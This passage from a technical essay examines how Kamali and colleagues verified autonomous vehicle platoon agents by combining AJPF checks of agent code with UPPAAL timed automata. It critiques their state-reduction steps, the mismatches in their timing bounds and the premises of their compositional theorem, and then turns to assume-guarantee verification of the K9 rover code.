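Removing empty states can hide endless loops. In the toy graph, state 2 has an arrow to itself for the run in which the leader never replies. That arrow disappears along with the state, so every request in the reduced graph leads to an agreement. A tool that searched only this graph would wrongly report that an agreement always arrives. The loss may be harmless in UPPAAL, where an automaton can wait in a state until another automaton sends it a message. It would matter if the loop came after the agreement, because an agent that can cycle through internal plans forever without changing lane would reduce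 to the same three states as one that works properly. If a modeller then added an invariant that forces the automaton to leave the "agreement" state, the model would guarantee a lane change that the program might never make.

The same step can also erase the difference between something that lasts and something that stops and starts again. Suppose the agent believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, loses this belief as the gap widens, and later regains it:

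`close --> (empty) --> close`

When the algorithm removes the middle state, it leaves two neighbouring states labelled "close", which are indistinguishable from a single long period of being close. The property "once the agent believes it is close enough, it always believes so" is therefore true in the reduced graph, although it is false in the original.

How serious this is depends on what the labels mean. If they list conditions that hold in a state, an empty label means that none of them holds, and deleting the state loses that information. If they list events that have just happened, an empty label means that nothing happened, and the state can be deleted unless it lies on an endless loop. However, two neighbouring "request" states would then represent two requests, so it would be wrong to merge them. Kamali and colleagues do not specify which meaning they intend. A belief in AJPF is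 a lasting condition, but they also write that a state can contain "new beliefs and a performing action", which sounds more like events.

One of their two additional functions merges states whose successors have the same propositions, even if the successors are different states. This is not safe in general. Consider two "request" states, a and b:

`a: request --> agreement --> change lane`

`b: request --> agreement --> give up`

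A one-step lookahead cannot distinguish a from b. If the function keeps a and deletes b, it removes the run in which the agent gives up. The automaton then lacks a trace that the program has, so trace inclusion fails.

The merge would be safe if the two "agreement" states were equivalent, but establishing that requires checking their successors too, and so on. Groote and Wijs avoid this problem by splitting groups of states instead of merging individual states. Their method first groups all states with the same label, then splits a group whenever some of its states can reach another group, directly or through their own group, and the rest cannot. They prove that once no group needs splitting, the states in each group are equivalent. The platoon functions also run until nothing changes, but this does not guarantee equivalence, since a series of faulty merges also ends.

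The other additional function removes a state that has the same propositions as a neighbour and connects the states on either side of it. The study justifies this in one sentence, saying that movement between identical states does not matter because timing plays no role at this stage. For lasting conditions, this is correct if all the exits from the removed state remain available. If only the removed state could lead to a withdrawn agreement, for example, deleting that exit would remove the withdrawal from the model. The function appears to preserve exits, because the reported number of transitions rose from 519 to 560 while the number of states fell by about half. Reconnecting a deleted state's predecessors to its successors can add transitions, which merging states never does.

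Kamali and colleagues do not prove that either function preserves the agent's behaviour. Their theorems about combining the results from AJPF and UPPAAL assume that the reduced agent has the same timing behaviour as the original. The 34-state automaton may still be correct, because the platoon procedures are mostly sequential, which leaves few chances to merge states wrongly. A tool could check this quickly. The algorithm by Groote and Wijs runs in time proportional to m log n, where m is the number of transitions and n the number of states, so it would easily handle a graph with 2,361 transitions. It would probably leave more than 34 states, since it would keep empty states wherever they affect behaviour.

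### The last step by hand

The agent automaton in UPPAAL has 29 locations (UPPAAL's term for states). Kamali and colleagues wrote it by hand from the output of the algorithm, partly because AJPF and UPPAAL divide behaviour into steps differently. AJPF records a state at the end of each reasoning cycle, and in one cycle an agent can both gain a belief and perform an action. UPPAAL's automata communicate through channels, and each transition can use only one channel. A single AJPF state may therefore become two consecutive locations, for example one for receiving the agreement and one for sending the lane-change command. The person who splits the state has to put the two events in the right order. The timing requirements also have to come from elsewhere, because AJPF's graph has no clocks.

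The 34 states became 29 locations, even though splitting states makes an automaton larger. The manual work must therefore also have merged or omitted some states, which the study does not list. Its conclusion says that the abstraction can be done automatically, but its future work section says that the team refined the UPPAAL models by hand and that full automation is the next step.

With this manual step, the model could again differ from the code. A fully automatic series of safe reductions would guarantee trace inclusion, at least for the environment in which AJPF ran the agent, but with a handwritten final automaton the guarantee depends on a person having copied everything correctly. The risk is much smaller than with the Remote Agent, because a second person could compare the 29 locations with the graph of 34 states in an afternoon, and a program could do it almost instantly.

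In an earlier version of the study, Kamali and colleagues had no extraction algorithm, so they built the UPPAAL automata by hand and used a different check. They wrote temporal formulas to describe the untimed behaviour of the automata and verified the formulas on the agent code with AJPF. If the formulas exclude everything that the automata exclude, the check establishes the trace inclusion that the argument needs.

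It is difficult to make the list of formulas complete. The three-state automaton above excludes an agreement before a request, a lane change before an agreement, and a second request after the agreement. If nobody writes a formula for the last case, the program may make a second request after the agreement, and AJPF will not report it. Every additional formula also requires another slow check. Even so, the method would work well with extraction. Engineers could derive the automaton from AJPF's graph, adapt it by hand, and then use formulas to check the parts they changed.

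Even a perfect extraction contains only the agent's responses to the inputs it received while AJPF was running it. Those inputs included no communication failures, so if an engineer later added an unreliable radio to the UPPAAL model, the agent automaton would not include the program's reactions to lost messages. The engineer would have to add communication failures to the environment model, run AJPF again and extract a new automaton.

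## Checking the timing of the whole platoon

AJPF can show that a follower's agent waits for an agreement before it changes lane, but it cannot show that the leader waits for a gap before it agrees, or how long the procedure takes. Kamali and colleagues check both in UPPAAL, on a platoon of one leader and three followers.

### Seven automata

The model consists of seven timed automata. The leader has one, and each follower has a vehicle automaton and an agent automaton, which is the 29-location reduction of the follower's agent program. The automata communicate through channels. A send and its matching receive happen at the same instant, and neither can happen without the other.

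The agent automaton has five regions: idle, joining, leaving, setting a new spacing and switching the steering. A clock named `process_time` measures how long the current procedure has taken. The automaton also includes the time radio messages take, but Kamali and colleagues do not state those values.

The vehicle automaton represents the controllers, the human driver and the road. It receives commands from the agent and responds when the action is complete:

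| Command | Time until the response |
|---|---|
| Change lane | 20 ± 5 seconds, or failure |
| Set a new spacing | 10 ± 5 seconds |
| Switch speed to automatic and close up | 10 ± 5 seconds |
| Switch speed to manual, or steering either way | None |

For a response time of "10 ± 5 seconds", a condition on the response sets the minimum of 5 seconds and an invariant sets the maximum of 15. UPPAAL covers every moment in between.

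These durations come from engineers' stability analysis of the controllers, which gave limits on quantities such as acceleration and sideways speed. Those limits restrict how fast a vehicle can complete each action. UPPAAL does not check the durations. If a loaded lorry needs 18 seconds to drop back, the model no longer describes it, even though the verified properties still hold in the model. Kamali and colleagues write that engineers can adjust the values in the model and the properties for other vehicles without affecting the result. They do not prove this, though repeating the check would be easy.

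### One request with the clock running

Suppose vehicle 3 wants to join in front of vehicle 2. If messages take no time, the stated durations give this timeline:

| What happens | Duration (seconds) | Time since the request (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 sends its request, and the leader tells agent 2 to make room | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle 2 drops back, and agent 2 reports to the leader | 5–15 | 5–15 |
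| The leader sends the agreement, and vehicle 3 changes lane | 15–25 | 20–40 |
| Vehicle 3 switches its speed to automatic and closes up | 5–15 | 25–55 |
| Agent 3 switches the steering and reports, and vehicle 2 returns to normal spacing | 5–15 | 30–70 |
| The leader confirms that vehicle 3 has joined | 0 | 30–70 |

If the lane change fails, agent 3 never reports. The leader therefore has a time limit equal to the longest total time for setting the space, changing lane and closing up. The stated durations give a limit of 15 + 25 + 15 = 55 seconds. When it runs out, the leader tells agent 2 to close the gap and returns to its idle state.

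This rule could be dangerous if the driver is slow rather than unsuccessful, because vehicle 3 might still be moving into the gap as vehicle 2 closes it. UPPAAL cannot find such a conflict because the automata do not represent positions or distances.

### What UPPAAL verified

The most important property for safety connects the leader's agreement to the gap. With the names shortened, it is:

`A□ ( (ready_3 && front_2) imply (told_2 && done_2) )`

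`A□` means "on every path, always", so the property is that whenever agent 3 has agreement to join in front of vehicle 2 and is ready to change lane, agent 2 has received the command to make room and has finished doing so. AJPF could not establish this by checking one follower, because it depends on the leader and two followers. The flag `done_2` becomes true when agent 2 reports to the leader, so the property guarantees only that agent 2 has reported a gap. Whether there are really 17 metres of free road depends on the sensors and controllers.

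A second property, concerning liveness, states that if agent 3 is waiting for an agreement to join in front of vehicle 2, then vehicle 2 eventually makes room. This relies on the model's assumptions that messages always arrive and that vehicles always set their spacing in time. A third property states that when vehicle 3 has finished joining, vehicle 2 has returned to its normal spacing.

The timed properties set bounds on each procedure:

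`A□ ( a2.join_completed imply (a2.process_time >= 50 && a2.process_time <= 90) )`

`A□ ( a2.leave_completed imply (a2.process_time >= 30 && a2.process_time <= 50) )`

Under these two formulas, every completed join takes 50 to 90 seconds and every completed departure takes 30 to 50. A platoon that nobody ever joined or left would also satisfy both. In their 2018 follow-up, with a leader and four followers, Kamali and colleagues ruled this out by verifying `E◇ a2.join_completed` and `E◇ a2.leave_completed`, where `E◇` means "on some path, eventually". They also verified that the model never deadlocks. These checks show that joining is possible, but no check could show that every request succeeds, since a driver can fail to change lane.

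### Why the check takes under three seconds

UPPAAL checked these properties in less than 3 seconds, while AJPF needed about 20 minutes for a single agent. UPPAAL was faster partly because the agent automaton is small, with 29 locations. Three such agents have 24,389 combinations of locations, before counting the leader, the vehicles and the clocks, but most of these combinations never occur.

Kamali and colleagues attribute the speed to the leader handling one request at a time. Two vehicles going through a ten-step procedure independently could interleave their steps in 184,756 different orders, but only two orders are possible if one vehicle has to finish before the other starts. While vehicle 3 is joining, vehicle 2 acts only when the leader tells it to change its spacing, and vehicle 1 has nothing to do.

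The leader's rule is partly a safety measure and partly a simplification. A leader that accepted two joins at opposite ends of a long platoon would need a new and probably slower check.

Every property above depends on the leader automaton. Kamali and colleagues describe extracting the follower's automaton from AJPF's graph, but they report no such extraction for the leader and instead define an automaton for its external behaviour. The leader's program could therefore differ from its model, as any program can differ from a handwritten model.

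### Bounds that do not match the durations

Kamali and colleagues explain the bounds on joining as the sum of four parts: waiting for the agreement, changing lane, closing up and waiting for the leader's confirmation. For leaving, they add the time to set the spacing and the time to change lane, and count the confirmation as immediate. The stated durations do not add up to the verified bounds:

| Procedure | Sum of the stated durations | Verified bounds | Difference at each end |
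|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | 30–70 seconds | 50–90 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Leaving | 20–40 seconds | 30–50 seconds | 10 seconds |

The lower bounds are a problem. If a vehicle could join in 30 seconds, the property would be false and UPPAAL would return that run as a counterexample. The model that UPPAAL checked must therefore contain delays that the stated durations do not include. The upper bounds are consistent with the stated durations, since a procedure that never takes more than 70 seconds also never takes more than 90.

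The study does not explain the difference. Kamali and colleagues give the same durations, bounds and list of parts in the 2016 version, so the difference did not arise during revision. The 2018 follow-up repeats the bounds.

The differences are proportional to the number of changes of spacing. A join includes two, one to open the gap and one to close it, while a departure includes one. If each change took 20 ± 5 seconds instead of 10 ± 5, the sums would be exactly 50 to 90 seconds for a join and 30 to 50 for a departure. Perhaps the model uses this longer time, or perhaps it adds a fixed delay of ten seconds to each change, for instance in the unstated message times, though ten seconds would be very long for a radio message.

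Neither possibility accounts for a vehicle that joins at the rear. No other vehicle has to make room for it, so changing lane and closing up should take 20 to 40 seconds, yet the property requires at least 50 seconds for every completed join. The model may treat joining at the rear differently from the written procedure. The full model is public, so anyone with UPPAAL could investigate by searching for a run in which a vehicle joins in under 50 seconds.

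The mismatch matters less for safety, because no safety requirement sets a minimum time for joining. But an engineer who wanted to use the bounds, for example to set the leader's time limit, would first need to know which durations they are based on.

### What the model idealises

Like the environment model for AJPF, the UPPAAL model excludes lost messages. Other researchers have modelled radio communication in more detail. *Towards Formal Analysis of Vehicle Platoons Using Actor Model*, for instance, checks a platoon under many combinations of message delays.

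The model also assumes that vehicles always set their spacing and close up in time. *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can depend on the road. It models a leader and three followers in a version of UPPAAL that uses many random simulations to estimate how likely a property is to hold. The model includes engine torque, wheel slip and friction. On dry asphalt, with a desired gap of 15 metres, all 138 simulated runs were free of collisions. On ice, with the same gap and a lower limit on torque, only 459 of 1,271 runs were.

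In one simulated run on ice, a vehicle left the platoon, the others sped up to close the gap, and the last one hit the vehicle in front of it. In the model by Kamali and colleagues, closing a gap takes 5 to 15 seconds and cannot fail. The simulations are limited too, because they sample behaviours instead of covering all of them, and Bernardeschi and colleagues assume perfect, instantaneous communication.

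Lane changes can fail in the 2017 model, but nothing in it represents the space that a vehicle moves into. In the 2018 follow-up, Kamali and colleagues added a lane-change controller to each follower. Before moving over, the vehicle signals that it wants the space, much as a driver uses an indicator. It then waits a limited time for any potential collision to clear, and gives up if none of the space becomes safe. UPPAAL verified that no potential collision exists while the vehicle is changing lane:

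`A□ ¬( s2.change && pc )`

`s2` is the controller of vehicle 2 and `pc` means "potential collision". The bounds on joining and leaving stayed the same because the wait for free space is part of the time already allowed for a lane change. However, a potential collision can arise in this model only while a vehicle with such a controller is requesting space. The model does not include a car from outside the platoon that suddenly swerves into the gap.

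### Longer platoons

Each UPPAAL check covers only one platoon size, so a result for three followers does not prove anything about four. Kamali and colleagues write that the verification works for a platoon of any length "by simply instantiating more vehicles and agents". UPPAAL can check a platoon of five or six followers if someone adds the automata, but no series of such checks covers every size.

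Parameterised verification means proving a property for every number of components at once. André, Jacobs and Lefaucheux (2025) point out in *Parametric disjunctive timed networks* that this problem quickly becomes undecidable for timed automata, especially when each component has several clocks, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every such network. Aminof, Rubin and colleagues (2016), in *Liveness of Parameterized Timed Networks*, cite a proof that liveness is undecidable for networks with continuous time and a special controller process, and a platoon leader is such a process.

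These results are about whole classes of networks, so a proof for a particular platoon design may still be possible. One method is to find a cutoff. *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014) defines this as a number of components such that if a property holds for that number, it holds for any number. According to *Parameterized Verification of Timed Networks with Clock Invariants* (2024), researchers can calculate cutoffs for some properties of networks whose components only check whether another component is in a certain location. Platoon agents exchange messages with particular partners, so this result does not apply to them directly.

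An informal argument suggests that the platoon has a small cutoff. Each join involves only the leader, the joining vehicle and the vehicle that makes room, while all the others wait. Three followers are enough to fill these roles and leave one bystander. Kamali and colleagues do not make this argument, and turning it into a proof would take more work. In practice, a proof for every length may be unnecessary, because the leader refuses new members once the platoon reaches its maximum length. Engineers could check each size up to that maximum. The 2018 check with four followers took about as long as the earlier one with three, which is encouraging but gives little evidence of how long a check with twenty would take.

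Adding instances also gives every vehicle the same durations. When vehicle 2 drops back by 12 metres, every vehicle behind it has to drop back too. Control engineers call a platoon string stable if such disturbances do not grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next. If a long platoon were not string stable, the last vehicles might need more than 15 seconds to settle, and UPPAAL would not detect this because the range of 10 ± 5 seconds is an input to the model.

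Waiting times also grow with the number of requests. An agent can send its request only when the leader is ready to receive it, so the 90-second upper bound can hold only if `process_time` excludes the wait for a busy leader. If ten vehicles want to join at once and each join takes the full 90 seconds, the last vehicle waits 13.5 minutes before its own procedure starts.

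## Combining the agent result with the system result

AJPF checked a follower's real program without clocks, and UPPAAL checked the whole platoon with clocks but without the real programs. Kamali and colleagues combine the two results with a theorem about a platoon of two vehicles.

The theorem would have been unnecessary if the whole system had been verified in a single model. In principle, such a model can combine clocks for the timing with relations that represent each agent's beliefs and intentions in each state. Kamali and colleagues decided against this because of AJPF's limits and the demands of certification, and because they had no detailed code for the radio protocol or the vehicle controls.

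### The theorem

The system S consists of two vehicles, two agents and the radio link between them:

S = V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms₁₂ ‖ A₂ ‖ V₂

The sign ‖ means that the parts run side by side and interact through messages and commands. Each part also has a simplified version, marked with a prime:

| Part | Full version | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A₁ and A₂, the agent programs with their beliefs, goals and intentions | A₁′ and A₂′, the input-output automata |
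| Vehicles | V₁ and V₂, timed automata for the controllers, the driver and the road | V₁′ and V₂′, the same automata without timing conditions |
| Radio link | Comms₁₂, a timed automaton | Comms₁₂′, the same automaton without timing conditions |

The requirement φ also has two parts. The agent properties, φa, concern what an agent believes, wants and does. The timing properties, φt, concern the platoon as a whole. Some of these involve no clock, despite their name. For example, one requires that there is a gap before the leader agrees to a request.

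Write S ⊨ φ for "every run of S satisfies φ". The theorem has three conditions:

- (a) V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms₁₂′ ⊨ φa
- (b) V₂′ ‖ A₂ ‖ Comms₁₂′ ⊨ φa
- (c) V₁ ‖ A₁′ ‖ Comms₁₂ ‖ A₂′ ‖ V₂ ⊨ φt

If all three hold, then S ⊨ φa ∧ φt.

In words, if each real agent satisfies the agent properties in an environment without clocks, and the timed system with simplified agents satisfies the timing properties, then the full system S satisfies both sets of properties. AJPF checks (a) and (b), and UPPAAL checks (c). Neither tool examines S, which contains both the real programs and the clocks.

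### The proof

The proof has five steps:

1. V₁′ and Comms₁₂′ over-approximate V₁ and Comms₁₂. By the transfer rule for over-approximations, (a) therefore gives V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms₁₂ ⊨ φa.
2. In the same way, (b) gives V₂ ‖ A₂ ‖ Comms₁₂ ⊨ φa.
3. The agent properties are local, meaning that each concerns a single agent. The two halves can therefore be joined, which gives S ⊨ φa.
4. The agent programs contain no timing conditions, so A₁′ and A₂′ have exactly the same timed behaviour as A₁ and A₂. Putting the programs back into (c) gives S ⊨ φt.
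5. Together, steps 3 and 4 give S ⊨ φa ∧ φt.

Step 3 works only if the combined system can do nothing that its first half could not do. In their 2018 follow-up, Kamali and colleagues state the general principle that parts running in parallel restrict one another, so their combined behaviour is a subset of the behaviour of each part.

This is enough for safety properties but not for liveness properties, because parts that restrict each other can bring the system to a halt. Suppose A₁ satisfies "the agent eventually changes lane" when its messages always go through. If A₂ never accepts a message from the radio link, the joined system may stop before the lane change. Step 1 can also hide a deadlock. A timed automaton gets stuck if it must leave a state within 3 seconds but may not leave before 5, and deleting both conditions frees it. For liveness, the theorem therefore also needs S to be free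 of deadlocks. Kamali and colleagues checked their timed automata for deadlocks in 2018 but do not report such a check in 2017.

A second theorem covers the opposite direction for timing. If S satisfies φt, then so does the system with simplified agents. Any violation of φt that UPPAAL finds is therefore also a violation in S. There is no such theorem for φa, and AJPF may raise a false alarm in which an agreement arrives far later than the real radio would deliver it. An engineer then has to rule it out by hand.

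Kamali and colleagues write that the result generalises easily to more vehicles. Trélat's *Compositional Verification* (2025) gives a version for n vehicles in a row, with a radio link between neighbours. As printed, this version fails to require a check of the last agent, and it checks each of the others with only one radio link, although an agent in the middle has two and can receive messages through both. The layout also differs from that of a platoon, where followers send their requests to the leader. A better generalisation would check each follower with its link to the leader, and the leader with all of its links at once, so the leader's check would grow with the number of followers.

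The method differs from assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that a component meets its property under an assumption about its surroundings, and then prove that the surroundings meet the assumption. Kamali and colleagues (2018) instead keep the general structure of the whole system in every check and simplify different parts of it each time. Engineers therefore don't have to work out a separate assumption for each component, but each check has to cover more states. The assumptions are also harder to see. Dennis and colleagues wrote "every message arrives" as a separate formula for their two rescue robots, whereas in the platoon theorem the same assumption is part of Comms₁₂.

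### Systems that break the premises

A small counterexample for each premise shows what the theorem needs.

**The environment must over-approximate.** Suppose the radio link can deliver an agreement and later withdraw it, but Comms₁₂′ omits withdrawals. The earlier toy program, which can change lane just after losing its agreement, then passes (a) but violates the property in S. This cannot happen if engineers derive Comms₁₂′ from Comms₁₂ only by deleting timing conditions, because this removes no events.

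However, Comms₁₂ is itself a model. Suppose it delivers an agreement only after a request, but a fault in the leader's program makes the real leader send one without a request. In S, parts can exchange a message only when both are ready for it, so the unrequested agreement never gets through, but a real radio would transmit it. All three conditions can then hold, and the theorem can be true of S, even though the real platoon does something that S cannot.

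Louise Dennis later described the simplified vehicles and radio link as an unstructured environment, in which inputs can arrive in any combination. Such an environment would include the unrequested agreement, but the platoon study reports a structured one.

**Agent properties must be local.** Let φa be "the two agents never give a lane-change command at the same moment". This property holds in (a) and (b) because neither has a second agent, but it can fail in S, where both agents may give the command at once. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2016), who work on proofs for systems with continuous motion, likewise warn that results about components do not always transfer to the whole system.

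The theorem as printed requires both halves to satisfy all of φa, including formulas about an agent absent from the check. Writing φa as a list of formulas that each concern one agent fixes this. Condition (a) then needs only the formulas about A₁, and (b) only those about A₂.

A check of the code covers one agent at a time, which limits what it can establish. Louise Dennis gives the example of verifying that the leader never sends an agreement unless it believes that a space has opened. Even combined with similar results for the other agents, this result establishes little about the behaviour of the whole system. A property that involves several vehicles has to be part of φt, which UPPAAL checks on automata.

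Kamali and colleagues allow a property to combine a timing claim with a belief claim, but not to put one inside the other. For example, they allow "the manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds, and the agent believes that it has started". They exclude "within 5 seconds, the agent believes that the manoeuvre has started" and "the agent believes that the manoeuvre will finish within 5 seconds".

Suppose a follower must believe, within 5 seconds of the leader's confirmation, that it has joined. AJPF can show that the agent eventually believes this, and UPPAAL can show that the confirmation arrives within 5 seconds. A program can satisfy both properties and still violate the requirement if it receives the confirmation and then waits up to 15 seconds for its vehicle to adjust its spacing before adding the belief.

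The restriction does not apply to beliefs that come directly from a message or a sensor, because the extraction algorithm turns them into ordinary labels that UPPAAL can time. UPPAAL still cannot time a conclusion that the agent draws internally. Requirements for emergencies may well involve such conclusions, for example "if the agent believes that the vehicle ahead has lost control, it starts braking within one second".

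**The agent's computation time must be negligible.** Suppose a leader waits exactly 15 seconds for a vehicle to report that it has made room, because the manoeuvre never takes longer. If the vehicle needs all 15 seconds and its agent then takes half a second to process the sensor reading, the report is late. The UPPAAL model omits this delay, so in the model the report is on time.

Trélat explicitly assumes that agent transitions are instantaneous. Kamali and colleagues mention only in a parenthesis that agents compute quickly, and give no measurements. The assumption is plausible for manoeuvres that take 5 to 25 seconds, but less so for emergency braking, where a short pause in the Java virtual machine could matter. Engineers could avoid the assumption by letting each agent step in the UPPAAL model take up to, say, half a second. They would then only have to test that the real program never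 takes longer.

The simplified agent must have the same input-output behaviour as the code. The proof infers this from the agent programs having no timing conditions, but that is not sufficient. Suppose neither program has timing conditions, but A₁ tells its vehicle to adjust its spacing twice and the simplified A₁′ does so only once. If each adjustment takes 5 to 15 seconds, the procedure takes 10 to 30 seconds with A₁ and 5 to 15 seconds with A₁′. UPPAAL would then verify a 15-second limit that the real program can exceed.

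For step 4, the main theorem therefore requires only trace inclusion, meaning that A₁′ can send and receive every sequence of events that A₁ can, and possibly more. The second theorem, which excludes false alarms, requires the sequences to match exactly. In one lemma of the 2018 follow-up, Kamali and colleagues describe the simplified agents as allowing more behaviour than the originals. In the other, they repeat that the timing is the same and cite the 2017 study, which gives only the argument from the absence of timing conditions.

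Louise Dennis also writes that the simplified agent omits edge cases, such as receiving an agreement it never requested, so A₁′ lacks some traces of A₁. This is harmless as long as the leader never sends such an agreement. But condition (c) also replaces the leader's program with an automaton, so the follower's simplification is justified only if the leader's program behaves like that automaton. This has to be established separately.

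### The evidence for each premise

Kamali and colleagues support the premises in very different ways:

| Premise | Support in the 2017 study |
|---|---|
| Deleting timing conditions removes no behaviour | A general argument in the proof |
| The timed automata describe the real vehicles and radio | Engineering analysis of the controllers, simulation and tests with rovers |
| Each agent property concerns one agent | Evident from the printed formulas |
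| No property mixes clocks and beliefs | Evident from the printed formulas |
| Agent computation takes no time that matters | Stated without measurements |
| The follower's automaton behaves like its program | An extraction algorithm and manual work, without a proof that the reductions are sound |
| The leader's automaton behaves like its program | No reported check |

Kamali and colleagues headed the argument "Proof" in the 2016 version and "Proof Sketch" in 2017. The later heading is more accurate because the argument depends on several premises that it does not prove.

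The UPPAAL model also differs from the one in the theorem, which has a separate automaton for the radio link. In UPPAAL, Kamali and colleagues added the radio's delays to the transitions of the agent automaton. With a separate link, an agent can do something else while its message is on its way. If the delay is part of the agent's own transition, the agent may have to wait until the message arrives, and the model then omits everything it could have done in the meantime. Such overlaps are rare because the leader handles one request at a time, but the study does not show that the two models are equivalent.

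### What "the actual agent code" covers

Kamali and colleagues write that their strategy verifies safety requirements of "the actual agent code", here the decision-making program of a follower, as well as of a model. They used AJPF to verify that this program satisfies a list of agent properties in every run that the two untimed automata allow. Messages always arrive in those runs, and the program contains no procedures for delayed messages.

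For the five safety requirements on joining and leaving, the printed properties divide the work as follows:

| Requirement | Established for the follower's program | Modelled, tested or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Change lane only after the leader confirms | No lane-change command before the agent believes it has an agreement | The leader agrees only after another vehicle has made room |
| Approach in the correct lane before automatic control | No automatic speed control unless the agent believes the lane change is complete | The vehicle really is in the lane |
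| Steer automatically only when close enough | No automatic steering unless the agent believes it is close enough | The distance is correct |
| Leave only with authorisation | No manual speed control unless the agent believes it has authorisation | The leader really sent the authorisation |
| Keep automatic control until the spacing is at its maximum | Only what follows from the row above | The leader authorises departure only after the vehicle has dropped back |

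The last row depends on an inconsistency in the study. In its written procedure, a vehicle receives authorisation and then drops back, but according to a note on the property about leaving, the leader sends its agreement only after the vehicle has reported the larger gap. If the note is right, an agent with authorisation has already dropped back. If the procedure is right, a program could switch to manual control as soon as it receives authorisation, while 5 metres behind the next vehicle, and still satisfy the printed property.

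The check did not cover some of the code on the vehicle. The abstraction layer is also written in Gwendolen, but Kamali and colleagues treat it as part of V₁ and V₂ and so replace it with an automaton. If this layer reported "close enough" at 200 metres instead of 20, the decision-making program would still pass every check, and automatic steering would come on far too early. Simulation would probably reveal such an obvious mistake, but might miss one that appears only in unusual conditions.

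Louise Dennis and Trélat both use the theorem to reach a conclusion that neither tool could establish alone, namely that no vehicle starts to join until the vehicle behind the intended space has made room. The argument has three links:

1. The agent gives no lane-change command before it believes that it has an agreement. AJPF checked this on the program.
2. The agent believes that it has an agreement only if the leader sent one.
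3. Whenever an agent has an agreement and is ready to change lane, the other vehicle has reported that there is room. UPPAAL checked this on automata.

The theorem joins the first and third links with "and", but the conclusion also depends on the second. That link is easy to overlook because "has an agreement" can describe both the belief and the message. It would fail if a plan in the program added the belief without a message, or if somebody forged a message. An engineer can rule out such a plan by checking every place in the code that adds the belief. Ruling out forgery requires secure radio communication, which is outside the model.

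The first link must also be in its "unless" form, which is stronger than Louise Dennis's wording. Kamali and colleagues verified the "unless" form, so the conclusion holds if the other two links do. However, the third link is a result about automata, so the conclusion as a whole is not a result about code.

The theorem allows engineers to replace one part of the system and repeat only the checks that involve it. When Kamali and colleagues added a lane-change controller in 2018, they reran UPPAAL but not AJPF. They argued that the new controller, with its timing and positions removed, exchanges the same sequences of messages with the agent as before, so condition (a) still holds. This argument is valid if the agent program has not changed. They write in the introduction that it is unchanged, but later that they reused it "with only minor changes". If those changes affected any of the plans,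 the AJPF result applies to the old program, and only another run of AJPF would establish condition (a) for the new one.

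## Other ways to divide the work between design and code

The platoon theorem depends on a simplified agent, and no tool compared that agent with the program it stands for. Other researchers have connected designs to code through a check on the code itself, a table of correspondences, a proof that carries over from an earlier system, or a rule for adding up probabilities.

### Computing an assumption from a design

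The basic statement of assume-guarantee reasoning is

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

which means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A, the system satisfies property P. For two components, the simplest rule is:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore, ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩

Every system satisfies "true", so the second premise requires M₂ to satisfy A in any environment, including one that contains M₁. Every run of the combined system therefore satisfies A, and by the first premise it also satisfies P.

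In the platoon, M₁ could be the program of a joining vehicle and M₂ everything else. P could be "the vehicle never changes lane before another vehicle has reported a gap", and A could be "the leader sends an agreement only after that report". Finding a suitable A is usually the hard part, because it must be strong enough for the first premise to hold but weak enough for the second to hold.

Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, compute A automatically for finite-state models and safety properties. In their example, the component consists of a writer and a mutex, which is a lock that only one party can hold at a time. The writer takes the mutex, changes a shared variable and releases the mutex. The environment can also change the variable. The property is that the two never do so at the same time. The method has three steps:

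1. **Combine.** Run the component alongside an automaton that enters an error state at the first violation. Treat the writer's actions as internal, since the environment cannot control them.
2. **Work backwards.** Mark every state from which the component can reach the error through internal actions alone. For example, suppose the environment starts changing the variable without taking the mutex. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the writer can now take the mutex and start too, and the environment cannot prevent this.
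3. **Extract.** Merge any states that the environment cannot tell apart, treating a merged state as an error if any of its members is one. Then delete the error states. The remaining automaton is the assumption.

If the second step marks the starting state, no environment can rule out a violation, and the method reports this. Here it does not, and the result is:

| Situation | The environment may | The environment must not |
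|---|---|---|
| It does not hold the mutex | Take the mutex | Start or finish a change |
| It holds the mutex | Start a change, or release the mutex | Finish a change it has not started |
| It is changing the variable | Finish the change | Start another, or release the mutex |

The automaton does not restrict actions that the component itself blocks, such as taking a mutex twice. It is the weakest assumption that guarantees the property, so an environment that violates it could cause a violation.

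### Using the assumption on the code of a Mars rover

*Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh, 2004) proposes using an assumption computed from a design to also divide a check of the source code. The method replaces M₁ and M₂ with the code of the two components and checks both premises again. If both hold, the code satisfies P, whether or not it follows the design. The design only supplies a promising A, so nobody has to prove trace inclusion between the design and the code.

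JPF can check the premises once an engineer has added a call at each relevant event in the Java code. Each call updates two small automata, one for the assumption and one for the property. JPF abandons a path if an event breaks the assumption, and reports a violation if an event breaks the property. JPF can only run complete programs, so the engineer also writes a driver that calls the component's operations in random order.

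The test case was K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA Ames. Several threads carry out its plans, including a main thread and a condition checker, which share a variable. After the main thread reads the variable, the condition checker must not read it until the main thread has cleared it. The team translated the developers' flowcharts by hand into about 700 lines of a modelling language, and their tool computed an assumption with six states. The assumption requires the main thread, after reading the variable under a certain lock, to keep that lock until it clears the variable.

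The main thread's design violated this assumption. If the thread read the variable and the condition it referred to was irrelevant, the thread went to sleep to wait for another, which automatically released the lock. The fix was to clear the variable before testing whether the condition was relevant.

The team then checked about 7,000 lines of Java, which an earlier project had translated from the rover's C++ code. JPF found the same error there. After the team corrected it, JPF verified the two threads together, but the first premise unexpectedly failed. On a developer's instructions, the team had built a second assumption into the design model, namely that the main thread always takes the lock before it uses the variable. The computed assumption therefore did not need to include it. Once the team added this second assumption, the first premise held, and JPF confirmed that the main thread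 satisfied both assumptions.

This failure shows how strong the link is. An engineer who trusted the design result would have had no reason to check whether the code met the second assumption, but the rule required that check.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2005), in *Learning-Based Assume-Guarantee Verification*, give the cost of the main checks on the corrected code:

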